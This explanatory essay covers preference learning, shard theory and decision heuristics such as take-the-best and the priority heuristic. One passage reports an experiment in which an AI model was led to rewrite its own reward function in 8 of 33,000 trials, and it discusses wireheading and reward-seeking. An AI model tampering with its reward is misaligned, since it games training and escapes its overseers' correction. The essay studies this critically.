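A version of the same dispute arises whenever a preference learner infers the reward behind an act. Suppose a woman comes home from a long run and chooses orange juice over water. She may be maximising fitness, since the calories would contribute to it. She may want the reward signal, the reinforcement her brain produces in response to a sweet taste. Or she may want the orange juice itself.

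If we scale each hypothesis so that juice scores 1 higher than water, the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 gives a 73% probability of choosing juice under all three. A learner that starts with a probability of one third for each hypothesis will therefore have the same probabilities after observing the choice.

But the hypotheses imply very different ways to help her. A machine that took fitness as her goal might withhold juice on days when she hadn't exercised and discourage her from using contraception. If it took the sweet-taste signal as her goal, it could replace the juice with a sweetener, or with a device that stimulated the right nerves, if someone built one. It would reliably buy oranges only under the third hypothesis.

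More choices can narrow this down. The learner could offer her the juice and an equally sweet soft drink. If she cares only about sweetness, she should pick the juice half the time, and if she prefers juice by a margin of 1, she should pick it 73% of the time. If she picks juice three times in a row, the odds for the juice hypothesis over the sweetness hypothesis are (0.73/0.5)³ ≈ 3.1 to 1, or about 76%. The learner can test the fitness hypothesis just by looking at the rest of her life, including how many children she has chosen to have.

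The choice is difficult partly because all three hypotheses are partly true of her. Sweet tastes are rewarding because liking them helped her ancestors reproduce, and that reward helps explain how she came to like juice, which is what she now goes to the fridge for. Yudkowsky distinguishes what caused taste buds, what they do in the body, what results from them today, and what eating chocolate means to the person eating it. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* similarly separates hunger, which evolution supplied, from a slice of Swiss cheese, which a hungry person has to work out how to get. Researchers disagree about how learning attaches such drives to particular objects, and about how much of what people value is innate.

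People do sometimes pursue the signal even when it greatly harms the rest of their lives. Symons cites a report that about half the men and a third of the women among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, smoke tobacco or cannabis. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back, for a twelve-hour supply. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and the men who smoked were poorer, which made it harder for them to marry. A learner that weighed only this effort would conclude that smoking was among the things they valued most. That might be right, or the learner might be helping to sustain an addiction that many of them would rather be rid of. Yudkowsky wants to keep the taste of chocolate and remove the harm, by redesigning either the chocolate or his biochemistry. Someone else might insist on real chocolate,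 even if the two of them had eaten exactly the same things.

Engineers could also hope to use evolution as a guide to how people decide, rather than to what they want. If engineers knew which human biases were sensible shortcuts in the environments where people evolved, they could build a learner that allows for those biases when it infers goals from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider this briefly in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They judge it extremely difficult in practice, and add that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case". They don't argue for this last claim, but the Swedish birth records support it. A learner that treats overeating as a sound response to scarcity is evaluating behaviour by its effect on fitness, and by that standard a deliberately small family would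 count as a mistake.

The method should still work where the two sets of goals overlap. Tooby and Cosmides describe someone deciding whether to walk under a tree that has a 95% chance of being free of predators. If the detour has a payoff of −1 and an attack has a payoff of −100, walking under the tree has an expected payoff of −5, so she should go round it even though it is very likely safe. A learner can explain her caution without modelling her attitude to children, because staying alive serves both her own goals and her fitness.

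## Shard theory: values as learned, situation-triggered motives

Shard theory tries to explain how people acquire specific motives. Evolution can explain why a hungry person likes sweet things, but not why one woman goes to the fridge for orange juice. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, set out the theory in 2022. They proposed that genes supply a crude set of reward circuits, and that a person's values develop from whatever those circuits reinforce. In their view, the result is a collection of motives, each active only in some situations. Pope and Turner hoped that understanding how people acquire values would help engineers instil them in AI systems.

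### From reflex to plan

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. They assume that genes fix the broad layout of the cortex but leave the local connections largely random, so a newborn has no ready-made circuit for recognising juice or dogs. They also assume that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and builds a model of the world by correcting its mistakes. Finally, they assume that the brain does reinforcement learning. When a hungry baby tastes sugar, an innate circuit produces a reward signal, and the thoughts and movements that led to the sugar become more likely in similar situations. Credit assignment is the process that determines which thoughts and movements become more likely.

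Shard theory's main example is a baby with a pouch of juice. She grabs the pouch more or less by accident, and the reward signal makes her more likely to reach for the next one she sees. At this stage, she has only a reflex. If the pouch is behind her, she does nothing, because she can't yet represent things that are out of sight.

Later, her model of the world has improved, and she knows that the pouch is behind her. She happens to turn round and sees the pouch, which triggers the old reflex, and she gets the juice. This time, the reward signal also strengthens turning round when she believes there is juice behind her. Her brain can add further steps in the same way. Once she can predict the results of her own movements, she can plan a route to the juice that she has never taken.

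Pope and Turner call this set of learned influences a juice shard. In general, a shard is a set of context-triggered influences on decisions that grew from similar past reinforcement. A person develops other shards at the same time. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone whose reward circuits respond to a friend's smile. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After enough repetitions, she has a friendship shard.

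A baby who kept turning back and forth between the juice and her mother would reach neither, so her brain has to settle on one plan. Pope and Turner describe this with the metaphor of bidding. A shard bids for a plan if its activity makes the brain more likely to carry the plan out, and bids against it if its activity makes that less likely.

### Wanting juice and wanting reward

Pope and Turner argue that the reward signal leads the baby to want juice rather than the signal itself, because credit assignment can only strengthen thoughts that contributed to what she did. She was thinking about the pouch, not about her reward circuits. On their account, natural selection worked similarly, since it favoured fitness but produced people who want other things.

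Suppose the baby grows up and a surgeon offers her an electrode that would stimulate her sugar circuits directly, a practice AI researchers call wireheading. She can predict that with the electrode she would drink less juice and see less of her friends, so her juice and friendship shards bid against the operation. Nothing in her history has given her a strong motive to accept it. Turner makes a similar point about drugs. Some textbook algorithms provably learn to get as much reward as possible, so if the most rewarding thing in the world were cocaine on another continent, they would learn to go and get it. But the proofs assume that the learner tries everything, which people don't do.

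A person's refusal of the electrode is good evidence that she isn't maximising her reward signal, but it isn't evidence against her having a utility function, because someone whose utility depended only on how many glasses of juice she drank would also refuse.

Shard theory also predicts that the refusal may not last after a trial. Rats that could press a lever to stimulate a particular part of their brain did so until they were exhausted, and ignored food even when they were starving. Pressing the lever reinforces lever-pressing, so on Pope and Turner's account the rat should want to press again. The Efe smokers who walked for hours to get tobacco may have acquired their motive the same way.

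Turner admits that many people care about reward to some extent. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. Some critics go further and argue that people are after reward itself. They say people seem, very roughly, to choose the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards, and a learner that did this well would pursue reward for its own sake. One critic who finds this plausible says he knows of no neuroscience that tests it directly.

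In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx separates the signal from the goal in another way, by treating reward signals as evidence about what is valuable. In the standard mathematical model, the reward both teaches the learner and defines what it should maximise. In his version, a hidden quantity θ defines what is valuable, and each reward signal helps the learner estimate it. Wireheading would then be like holding up the needle of a fuel gauge by hand. This explains the refusal to wirehead as well as shard theory does, but keeps something close to a utility function, which the person is trying to discover.

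In 2022, Turner argued that a learner was very unlikely to become a reward-seeker early on, because it wouldn't yet have the concept of reward. This seems right about people, who come to value their friends long before they hear of reward circuits. But a language model learns about reward from text before its reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had overlooked this.

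Turner still expects reward-seeking to be rare without deliberate encouragement, and cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, into rewriting its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This result supports his prediction for one AI system but is weak evidence about people, and Turner notes that different motives can produce identical behaviour. He says he would be proved wrong if a system, after ordinary training, tampered with its reward signal and chose reward without finishing the task over finishing it without reward, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks.

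### Three familiar inconsistencies

Pope and Turner use the theory to explain why people behave differently in situations that seem alike. Many who would ruin their clothes to pull a drowning child out of a pond don't give what the clothes cost to save a child abroad. On their account, people have often earned smiles and thanks by helping someone nearby, so a child in front of them strongly activates the motives they learned this way. A distant child known only from an appeal activates those motives less, because the situation resembles few of the earlier ones. A utility function could fit both choices by assigning more value to nearby children, but many of the same people would deny that distance matters.

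Pope and Turner's next example is a shopper who avoids the sweets aisle so that she won't be tempted. If she had one fixed ranking of sweets, health and leisure, she could walk down the aisle and buy nothing. They say that seeing sweets activates her sweets shard, so her other shards, which can plan ahead, steer her away from the aisle.

They give no formula, though readers have asked for one. A simple version would be

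V(plan, context) = Σᵢ wᵢ(context)·bᵢ(plan),

where bᵢ is how strongly shard i favours the plan and wᵢ is how active the context makes that shard. Suppose her sweets shard favours buying chocolate by 3, and her health shard opposes it by 1. The health shard always has a weight of 1, while the sweets shard has a weight of 0.2 at the shop door and 1 in front of the shelf. At the door, buying chocolate comes to 0.2·3 − 1 = −0.4, so she doesn't want it. In the aisle it comes to 3 − 1 = 2, so she would buy it. If going the long way round costs her 0.1, then at the door a detour (−0.1) is better than a walk that she knows will end with chocolate (−0.4).

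A defender of utility functions could reasonably reply that resisting chocolate may be unpleasant, and that a shopper who counts that unpleasantness among her outcomes may do well to avoid the aisle. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to ask whether she regards the chocolate she buys as a mistake once she is back outside.

In the last example, many people prefer $500 today to $505 tomorrow, but prefer $505 in 366 days to $500 in 365 days. Economists often assume that each day's delay multiplies the value u of a sum of money by some constant d. Choosing the $500 today then implies u(500) > d·u(505). For the later pair, both sides are multiplied by d³⁶⁵, which cancels, so the same person should still take the $500. Pope and Turner suggest that the chance of money now activates different shards from the chance of money next year, but they admit that they can't yet explain why.

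### Bids and grades

Pope and Turner give two reasons why values of this kind are not a utility function. One is that a utility function grades every option, including outcomes the person will never think of, whereas a shard only pushes for or against options. A woman's juice shard influences her when a plan involving juice comes to mind, and has no effect on her choice between two novels. The difference matters most for how people search. Someone maximising a grade should keep looking for whatever scores highest, however strange it is. The juice shard gives the woman a reason to walk to the fridge when she is thirsty, but no reason to search for the arrangement of the world that contains the most juice.

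In an ordinary choice, once a few plans have come to mind, a person picks the one with the highest combined bid from her shards. An observer who only saw her choose between the same few plans in one place could therefore describe her choices with a utility function.

Their other reason, that values vary with context, is harder to answer. If the weights in the formula never changed, V would be an ordinary utility function with the shards as its terms. Because they do change, the shopper prefers chocolate to nothing in the aisle but has the opposite preference at the door. The defender can add context to the function, but as Choi and colleagues showed with their hidden factor ω, that explains nothing unless someone specifies beforehand how context affects preferences. Shard theory suggests a way to do this. A shard should be most active in situations like those in which it was reinforced, so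 someone who knew the person's history could predict the weights without first seeing her choices.

### Learned and innate values

The assumption of a largely random cortex drew the sharpest criticism. In October 2022, an evolutionary psychologist argued that shard theory was close to a blank-slate theory, in which people inherit a few simple drives and learn everything else. He cited the heritability of values, the share of the variation in a population that genetic differences account for. A 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and over 14 million twin pairs, found an average heritability of 0.49. Political values are about 40% heritable, and religious attitudes, moral attitudes and tastes in food are also heritable. The family a child grows up in usually accounts for very little of the variation.

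Pope was surprised to be taken for a blank-slate theorist, and said he would have guessed a heritability of about 50%. Innate reward circuits can differ between people. If a girl finds novelty more rewarding than her brother does, she will be reinforced for different things and may end up with different politics, even though neither child has a gene for supporting a particular party. Turner makes the same point about mathematical ability, which is also heritable, though evolution probably didn't wire in any mathematics.

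The critic also argued that if genes only set up the reward system before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates, but it often grows. The heritability of intelligence, for example, rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Pope replied that he would expect this because the reward system keeps reinforcing behaviour throughout life. Similarly, an artificial learner acts at random at first, and its reward function shows in its behaviour only after training.

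These replies are good, but Pope says that shard theory doesn't strongly predict any particular level of heritability and probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism. So the twin studies neither refute the theory nor support it. They are also a poor test of how much people learn from their culture, because researchers usually compare families within one culture, and what everyone in that culture learns can't explain differences between its members.

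The more important question is what genes can build. Pope and Turner argue that genes can't directly make someone afraid of death, because the idea of death forms during life, in a place in the brain that genes can't specify in advance. The critic found this confused, objecting that genes don't need to locate a spine to build one. But Pope and Turner's claim is about connecting an innate circuit to an idea the brain has to learn. A commenter in *The heritability of human values* takes a middle position, that a genetic disposition to fear death is possible but would have to work indirectly, presumably through learning.

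The kibbutz children illustrate a possible indirect route, since their brains needed only a response to growing up close together, not an innate idea of a sibling. If selection produced many such responses, people start life with far more than a liking for sugar and smiles. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't read much evolutionary psychology but expected to find most of it implausible.

Pope also argues that the genome, at about 3 billion base pairs, is too small to specify all the brain's connections, so the brain must learn most of its contents. A commenter objected that a short program can produce a very long output. Genome size limits how intricate the innate design can be, but a simple rule can still shape the whole cortex. Turner has said that the theory's account of learning could hold even if the cortex doesn't start out random, but that he would then wonder what other ways evolution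 had found to influence values.

### Reasoning, imitation and language

Another objection is that reinforcement is only one way people learn. Children imitate adults from infancy, and people plan their lives around ideas they have heard but never tried. Someone may reach for a juice box because juice was rewarding in the past, remember that it belongs to a colleague, and put it back. Critics say shard theory describes the impulse to reach for the juice better than the memory that stops it. One critic suggests that people acquire most of their values through language, which passes on rules that societies developed over generations for living in large groups.

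De Font Reaulx gives the example of a man who wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories, and then wants it less. No donut has ever made him ill, and he hasn't taken a bite. Credit assignment therefore has nothing new to work on, and inference alone seems to have changed his desire.

Shard theorists can answer that shards respond to predicted consequences. The label changes what he expects the donut to do to him, which activates a health shard that had been inactive. His donut shard may be as strong as before, but the health shard now competes with it. This is plausible, though it leaves open where the health shard came from. Few people have received a reward signal for avoiding heart disease. More likely they learned to care about health through other rewards, such as a parent's approval, and through a lot of talk about it. The further a motive is from any particular reward, the more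 its explanation depends on the brain's model of the world and the less on reinforcement.

### How new it is, and how testable

Several researchers doubt shard theory's new claims and think its true ones were already known. Biologists already describe the lamprey, a primitive fish, much as Pope and Turner describe the baby. Different regions of its brain prompt it to mate, flee or track prey. Each sends a signal to a structure called the striatum, which lets the region with the strongest signal control the muscles. Theories of the mind as a collection of agents are decades old, and behavioural economists have long argued that people construct preferences when asked for them. Turner says that shard theory, unlike the economists' work, aims to predict which motives will form in a person's brain from its initial wiring and its rewards.

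That aim would be easier to assess if the theory ruled out more possibilities. When a reader asked for falsifiable predictions, a proponent replied that one should test the theory's assumptions. The theory would be in doubt if the brain did no reinforcement learning, or if the mind consisted mostly of specialised modules that evolution had designed. The proponent conceded that a person with a suitable history could develop almost any set of shards, and added that people's values do vary widely.

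Shard theory is hard to test because hardly anyone's history of reinforcement is on record. A theorist who sees someone help a neighbour and ignore a charity can always suppose that neighbours have smiled at that person more. To show that the theory can't explain just anything, Pope and Turner invent a bias that makes people timid when tall sunflowers surround them. They find no plausible past rewards that would produce it, so the theory correctly doesn't predict it. But they already knew the bias was made up. A fair test would be to predict an unknown bias from a known history. They do name one experiment, on pigeons, as evidence against their account.

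*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* recommends judging each of the theory's claims separately. That seems right, because some are better established than others. Few scientists would dispute that the brain learns from reinforcement or that situations influence which motives are active. It is much less certain that the cortex starts out mostly random, or that reinforcement explains abstract values such as honesty. Turner says that he burned out before developing the theory past its basics, and that he hadn't yet confirmed some of his basic suspicions by experiment.

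### Whether reflection unifies shards

A person who notices that she wants chocolate in one place but not in another may try to resolve the conflict. If everyone who reflected long enough ended up with one consistent set of priorities, shard theory would describe people's values before that reflection, and a utility function might still describe the values they reach after it.

The avoided aisle suggests how this could happen. The health shard can plan, so it keeps the shopper away from the place where the sweets shard would be strongest. Each detour also deprives the sweets shard of reinforcement, and without it a shard should gradually weaken. Over the years, motives that can plan ahead would displace those that only react to her immediate surroundings. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* calls the theory incomplete rather than wrong, and predicts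 that a more goal-directed shard, or a group of them, will eventually take control. Some summaries of shard theory already include this claim.

Dieting is a counterexample to the idea that planning motives reliably take over. Most people who have tried to diet know that they don't always follow their plans, and many middle-aged people still have trouble resisting sweets.

*Shard theory*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, suggests that large shards may be sophisticated enough to model as negotiating with one another. Weakness of will would then be a failed bargain, and a change of heart after moral reflection would be a new one. One sceptic doubts that brain circuits do anything so elaborate, and expects either a single goal-directed shard or a merger of several. Others complain that shard theorists have worked so hard to refute the rational-maximiser model that they neglect the most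 interesting question, which is how a fairly rational person emerges from a collection of shards.

Even if the shards merged completely into one utility function, the result might be bad. Defenders argue that any utility function the shards settled on should look acceptable to all of them beforehand, so it shouldn't recommend anything they could foresee to be bizarre or terrible. A critic replies that the shards might choose badly, since none of them needs to be very intelligent. A man who decides that only his work matters may have unified his values or may be ignoring most of them.

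There is little direct evidence on how far reflection resolves conflicts between a person's values. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants often left a conflict unresolved after seeing it, but the stakes were small and they had only a few minutes to think. People might work harder to reconcile their career with their marriage. They would also find it harder, because they would have to notice the contradiction themselves instead of having someone point it out, as in the laboratory.

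## Simple rules matched to their environments

Shard theorists say more about where a person's motives come from than about how those motives lead to a choice. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues have studied that second step since the 1990s. They think people mostly decide using heuristics, simple rules that ignore part of the available information.

One of their examples, a fielder catching a high ball, contrasts well with Friedman's billiards player. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that such a fielder behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, cite experiments in which players used a much simpler rule. When the ball is high, the player fixes his gaze on it, starts running, and adjusts his speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant. This takes him to where the ball lands without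 his having to calculate the spot. The equations and the rule agree about where he ends up, but the rule also predicts when he will fail. It doesn't work just after the ball is hit, when he must instead run so that the ball seems to rise at a constant rate.

Economists usually call a person rational if her choices are consistent with one another. Gigerenzer and Todd instead judge a rule by how well it works in the environment where a person uses it, a standard they call ecological rationality. By this standard, no rule is good or bad in general, so a person needs a collection of rules, each suited to certain environments. Gigerenzer calls this collection the adaptive toolbox.

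### Take-the-best

Take-the-best is a rule for inferring which of two things scores higher on a measure the person can't look up. Suppose a visitor wants to guess which of two towns has more people. She knows how five other towns rank by size, and she knows four facts, which psychologists call cues, about each.

| Town (largest first) | State capital | Top-league team | University | Port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
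| Ashby | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Barton | no | yes | yes | no |
| Colby | no | no | no | yes |
| Denham | no | yes | no | yes |
| Elton | no | no | no | no |
| **Validity** | 4/4 | 5/6 | 3/4 | 4/6 |

A cue's validity is the number of correct inferences it gives, divided by the number of inferences it allows. Having a team separates six pairs of towns, and in five of them the town with the team is larger. The exception is Colby, which is larger than Denham but has no team. The visitor then follows three steps:

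1. Go through the cues in order of validity.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two towns differ.
3. Infer that the town with the "yes" is larger.

The two new towns are Fenton, which has only a team, and Garton, which has a university and a port. Neither is a state capital, so the visitor moves on to the team and guesses that Fenton is larger without considering the university or the port. Someone who used tallying, a rule that counts the cues in each town's favour, would have picked Garton by two to one.

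In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared both rules with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the best weight for each cue. They tested each method on 20 data sets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate, fitting it to half of the data and using it to predict the other half. On average, take-the-best predicted most accurately, although it looked up only 2.4 cues per comparison and the other two looked up 7.7. Experienced decision theorists had guessed that it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

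Take-the-best sometimes beat regression by a very small margin. When comparing the populations of 83 German cities, take-the-best got 72.2% of new comparisons right and regression got 71.9%, even though take-the-best ignored most of the information.

### Why ignoring information can help

Statisticians divide the error of a prediction method into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

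Bias is how far off the method's average prediction is across all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the variation in outcomes that no method can predict.

Suppose a café sells 100 lunches a day on average, with a standard deviation of 20. A new owner, who doesn't know this, could predict tomorrow's sales from the average of the n days she has seen. This estimate has no bias, but its variance is 400/n because it depends on which days she saw. She could instead always predict 90, a figure she heard from a neighbour, which has a bias of −10 and no variance. Day-to-day variation in sales adds 400 to the expected squared error of either method. After one day, the expected squared error is 800 for her own average and 500 for the neighbour's figure. After four days, both are 500. After sixteen, her average is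 better, with an error of 425.

Take-the-best succeeds for the same reason as the neighbour's figure. Regression estimates how much each cue matters given all the others, and with few observations those estimates vary a lot between samples. Take-the-best ignores how the cues depend on one another. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a "greedy" version, which recalculates the validity of each cue given the cues before it. The greedy version fits known data better, but take-the-best usually predicts better on real data sets.

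Some researchers suspected that regression was too weak a competitor. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, report that take-the-best also beat three well-known machine-learning algorithms at most or all sample sizes in four of the 20 data sets. They add that take-the-best must do poorly in some environments. Gigerenzer and Brighton had already constructed an environment in which its greedy version won.

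These results support biased methods more clearly than they support deciding on a single cue. Ridge regression, for example, also accepts some bias to reduce variance, but it does so by shrinking the cues' weights and can keep all the cues. The data sets were also small. The café owner's own average becomes more accurate than the neighbour's figure after four days, and a person who has made the same kind of choice hundreds of times may have less need of a crude rule.

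### Choosing among tools

Gigerenzer and Brighton describe three ways in which people come to use one heuristic and not another, the simplest of which is through memory. Suppose someone is betting on the 2003 Wimbledon match between Andy Roddick and Tommy Robredo. If she has heard only of Roddick, she can bet on the name she recognises. If she has heard of both but knows nothing else, she can bet on the name that came to mind faster. If she can recall facts about both players, she can use take-the-best. At Wimbledon in 2003 and 2005, betting on the recognised name predicted winners at least as well as the official rankings and the seedings.

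People also learn from results. Rieskamp and Otto proposed a model in which reinforcement strengthens whole heuristics instead of single actions. The model is close to shard theory, but with rules in place of motives.

Finally, people respond to how well a rule suits the question. Recognising the name of a Swiss city is a good guide to its population, with a validity of 0.86, but little better than guessing as a guide to its distance from the town of Interlaken, with a validity of 0.51. In an experiment by Pohl, 89% of participants relied on recognition when they judged population, and 54% still did when they judged distance.

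Gigerenzer and Brighton admit that psychologists are far from fully understanding how people select heuristics. Until they know more, a theorist can fit the toolbox to any choice after the fact, as with Choi and colleagues' ω. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore want researchers to specify in advance where they expect people to use a rule, and to compare several models on each individual. Bergert and Nosofsky compared models person by person and concluded that the vast majority of their subjects used take-the-best. Newell, Weston and Shanks found weaker support, since only a third of their participants followed all three steps of the rule. But they required 90% agreement with the rule, and participants on average followed each step between 75% and 92% of the time.

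### From facts to preferences

All of these contests have a right answer, because one town is larger and one player wins. A woman choosing between two jobs has no such answer to check. The success of take-the-best therefore shows that simple rules are good at finding facts, but it doesn't show what she wants. Anyone who claims that a rule serves her well in choosing a job has to say by what standard, and a utility function is one way to supply it.

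Take-the-best is consistent with a utility function when the cues are yes-or-no questions. Each town's answers form a binary number, with the most valid cue first. Fenton is 0100, or 4, and Garton is 0011, or 3, so take-the-best picks Fenton. If the woman compares jobs the same way, asking first whether each is in her home town, then whether it is permanent, and so on, her choices will be transitive. A preference learner that gave the four questions weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 would predict all of them.

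The two accounts can part when a rule uses thresholds, so that small differences don't count.

### The priority heuristic

In 2006, Eduard Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed such a rule for gambles, the priority heuristic. For gambles that can only win money, it works as follows:

1. Compare the smallest amounts each gamble can pay. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest possible prize, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
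2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting those minimum amounts. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize.

The rule reproduces the choices that Allais found hard to reconcile with expected utility. Between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a small chance of nothing, the minimums are $2,400 and $0, so step 1 picks the certain money. In the second pair, both minimums are $0 and the chances of getting nothing, 66% and 67%, are too close to matter, so step 3 picks the gamble with the $2,500 prize. The heuristic does this without any adjustable numbers, whereas cumulative prospect theory has five. (In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's alternative to expected utility, people judge gains and losses from a reference point and give small probabilities too much weight.) Brandstätter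 and colleagues found that the priority heuristic predicted the majority's choice better than cumulative prospect theory did on 260 problems from four data sets.

The rule also predicts cyclic preferences, like the car buyer's, which no utility function can do. An example uses three gambles: a 50% chance of $100, a 44% chance of $110, and a 38% chance of $120. The first two differ by 6 points in the chance of winning nothing, so step 3 picks the $110. For the same reason, it picks $120 over $110. But the first and last differ by 12 points, so step 2 picks $100 over $120.

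Birnbaum (2010) used a specific model from the same family of rules to look for cycles of this kind and did not find them. He also tested three other properties that such rules must have, and people systematically violated all three. One of these properties is that if the most important feature decides a choice, no improvement in the less important ones can reverse it. People did reverse such choices, so they make trade-offs that the rules forbid.

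The rule also gives some absurd answers. Offered $11 for certain or a 99% chance of $100, a person following it would take the $11, because the minimums differ by more than $10. Its proponents avoid this by restricting the rule to gambles of similar average value. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) therefore included, as a rival model, a version of the heuristic in which people pick the gamble with the higher average whenever one average is more than twice the other. That repair seems sensible, but telling which gambles have similar averages takes much of the arithmetic that the heuristic was supposed to avoid.

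*Process models deserve process data* examines how people look at gambles before choosing. It finds that the priority heuristic captures some of the attention people pay to outcomes but misses major features of how they move between pieces of information. Fiedler (2010), in *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, varied the heuristic's three reasons independently and found no support for it.

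Utility models also do badly on this test. A person who calculates an average should look back and forth between the prizes and chances within one gamble, but *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* reports that people split their attention fairly evenly between looking within and across gambles. In its own experiments, people seemed to rely more on the priority heuristic when a choice was difficult and to make more trade-offs when it was easy. If so, they may well have a toolbox of strategies, and it was a mistake to expect any one of them to explain most choices between gambles.

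### Ten thousand gambles

Joshua Peterson and colleagues published a much larger test in 2021. According to *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024), 14,711 online workers made over a million decisions, with money at stake, on 13,006 randomly generated pairs of gambles. About 9,800 of these pairs had fully stated odds and independent payoffs. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reports that a neural network free to learn any pattern predicted the choices better than every existing psychological theory once trained on all the data.

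The bias–variance argument gives us reason to expect this result. With data on a few hundred gambles, a theory's built-in assumptions keep its predictions stable, but with thousands, a flexible method can predict well without them. The network's better predictions therefore show that the theories are incomplete, but they are only weak evidence about whether people calculate or follow rules. The network also predicted the share of people who would choose each gamble, and the same share can have different causes. If 60% choose one gamble, everyone may be wavering between the two, or the same 60% of people may always prefer it.

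*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes an algorithm that searched for short formulas that people can read and that fit the same data. It rediscovered expected utility theory and prospect theory, and its version of prospect theory predicted 82.4% of preferences, compared with 82.33% for an earlier version built from neural networks. Its best formula keeps prospect theory's curved utilities and weighted probabilities but focuses on the advantages each gamble has over the other.

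Formulas that weigh prizes by their chances do well on gambles, though prospect theory's distorted weights violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition. Prospect theory may also do well because it is flexible. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) finds that a three-parameter version achieved 95% of the possible improvement over a naive guess on a set of 25 lotteries, and warns that the theory might be flexible enough to mimic almost any pattern on those lotteries. Simple rules can also match the predictions of utility models under many conditions. In *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, a simulated chooser does this by finding the feature on which two options differ most and taking the option that is better on it, without ever computing a utility.

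*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes a language model that learned to reason in words about why people choose one gamble over another. Its explanations included risk-seeking, uncertainty aversion, anchoring bias and simplification. Gigerenzer and Brighton would object that these are only labels. Psychologists once used the word "representativeness" to explain both why gamblers expect a run of reds to end and why basketball fans expect a run of baskets to continue. A list that contains both risk-seeking and uncertainty aversion can also explain opposite choices, unless something determines beforehand which of them will apply.

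Supporters of ecological rationality can also argue that gambles are a poor test of their view. The experimenter states every prize and probability, so people have nothing to estimate from a small sample, and ignoring information can't reduce variance. That objection is fair for take-the-best, but Gigerenzer and his colleagues chose to extend their approach to gambles.

### Risk or confusion

Economists usually treat the odd patterns in these choices as attitudes to risk. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested whether the patterns persist without risk. Participants valued ordinary lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and "mirrors", such as 10% of $25 for certain, which is $2.50. They valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries, as if they were distorting probabilities and fearing losses, even though the mirrors involved no probabilities and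 they couldn't lose. Participants with stronger anomalies in one task also tended to have stronger anomalies in the other.

If Oprea is right, a preference learner that sees someone overpay for long shots should not infer that she enjoys risk. She may find the calculation difficult and settle for a rough answer.

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and two colleagues reanalysed the data in 2025. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, they argue that the match between lotteries and mirrors came from the 75% of participants who made errors on the comprehension questions. These people also chose plainly worse options five to ten times as often as participants in earlier studies. On this view, most of them had misunderstood a confusing experiment, so their answers are weak evidence about prospect theory. In *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, Sohn and co-authors (2025) argue that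 the method of asking for valuations was at fault.

Oprea replied that his critics had refuted claims he never made. He said he had argued only that complexity influences how people value lotteries, and that he did not want to discard prospect theory, which he regards as a description whose meaning was always uncertain.

The critics make a strong case that the experiment is not evidence about people who understand what they are choosing. But the confused 75% still matter for preference learning, because people choosing a pension or a phone contract may be just as confused, and algorithms record their choices without first checking that they understood the options.

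### Heuristics as the best use of limited computation

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths offer a way to accept most of this evidence and keep the utility function. They propose that people make the best use of limited time and computation, a view they call resource rationality. Out of the heuristics h available to her, a person should use the one that maximises

E[u(outcome of using h)] − cost(h),

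where u is her ordinary utility function and the cost covers the time and effort of thinking.

Suppose a woman is buying a kettle. If she weighs every feature, she can expect a kettle worth 10 to her, less 1.5 for the time and effort of choosing. If she uses take-the-best, she can expect one worth 9.5, less 0.2. Take-the-best is better, by 9.3 to 8.5. Now suppose she is buying a flat, and the values are a hundred times larger but the time and effort are the same. Weighing every feature is then better, by 998.5 to 949.8. An observer would see her decide by one feature for the kettle and by many for the flat, but her utility function is the same in both cases.

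Gigerenzer and Brighton accept that thinking takes time and effort but don't think saving them explains why heuristics work. The neighbour's figure beats the café owner's average on the first day, even if the owner can calculate effortlessly, because she lacks data. But the two views are similar, since a person who makes sensible use of limited data may also end up with a simple rule. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, derive take-the-best from probabilistic inference on training data by a learner that can only use models of a restricted kind.

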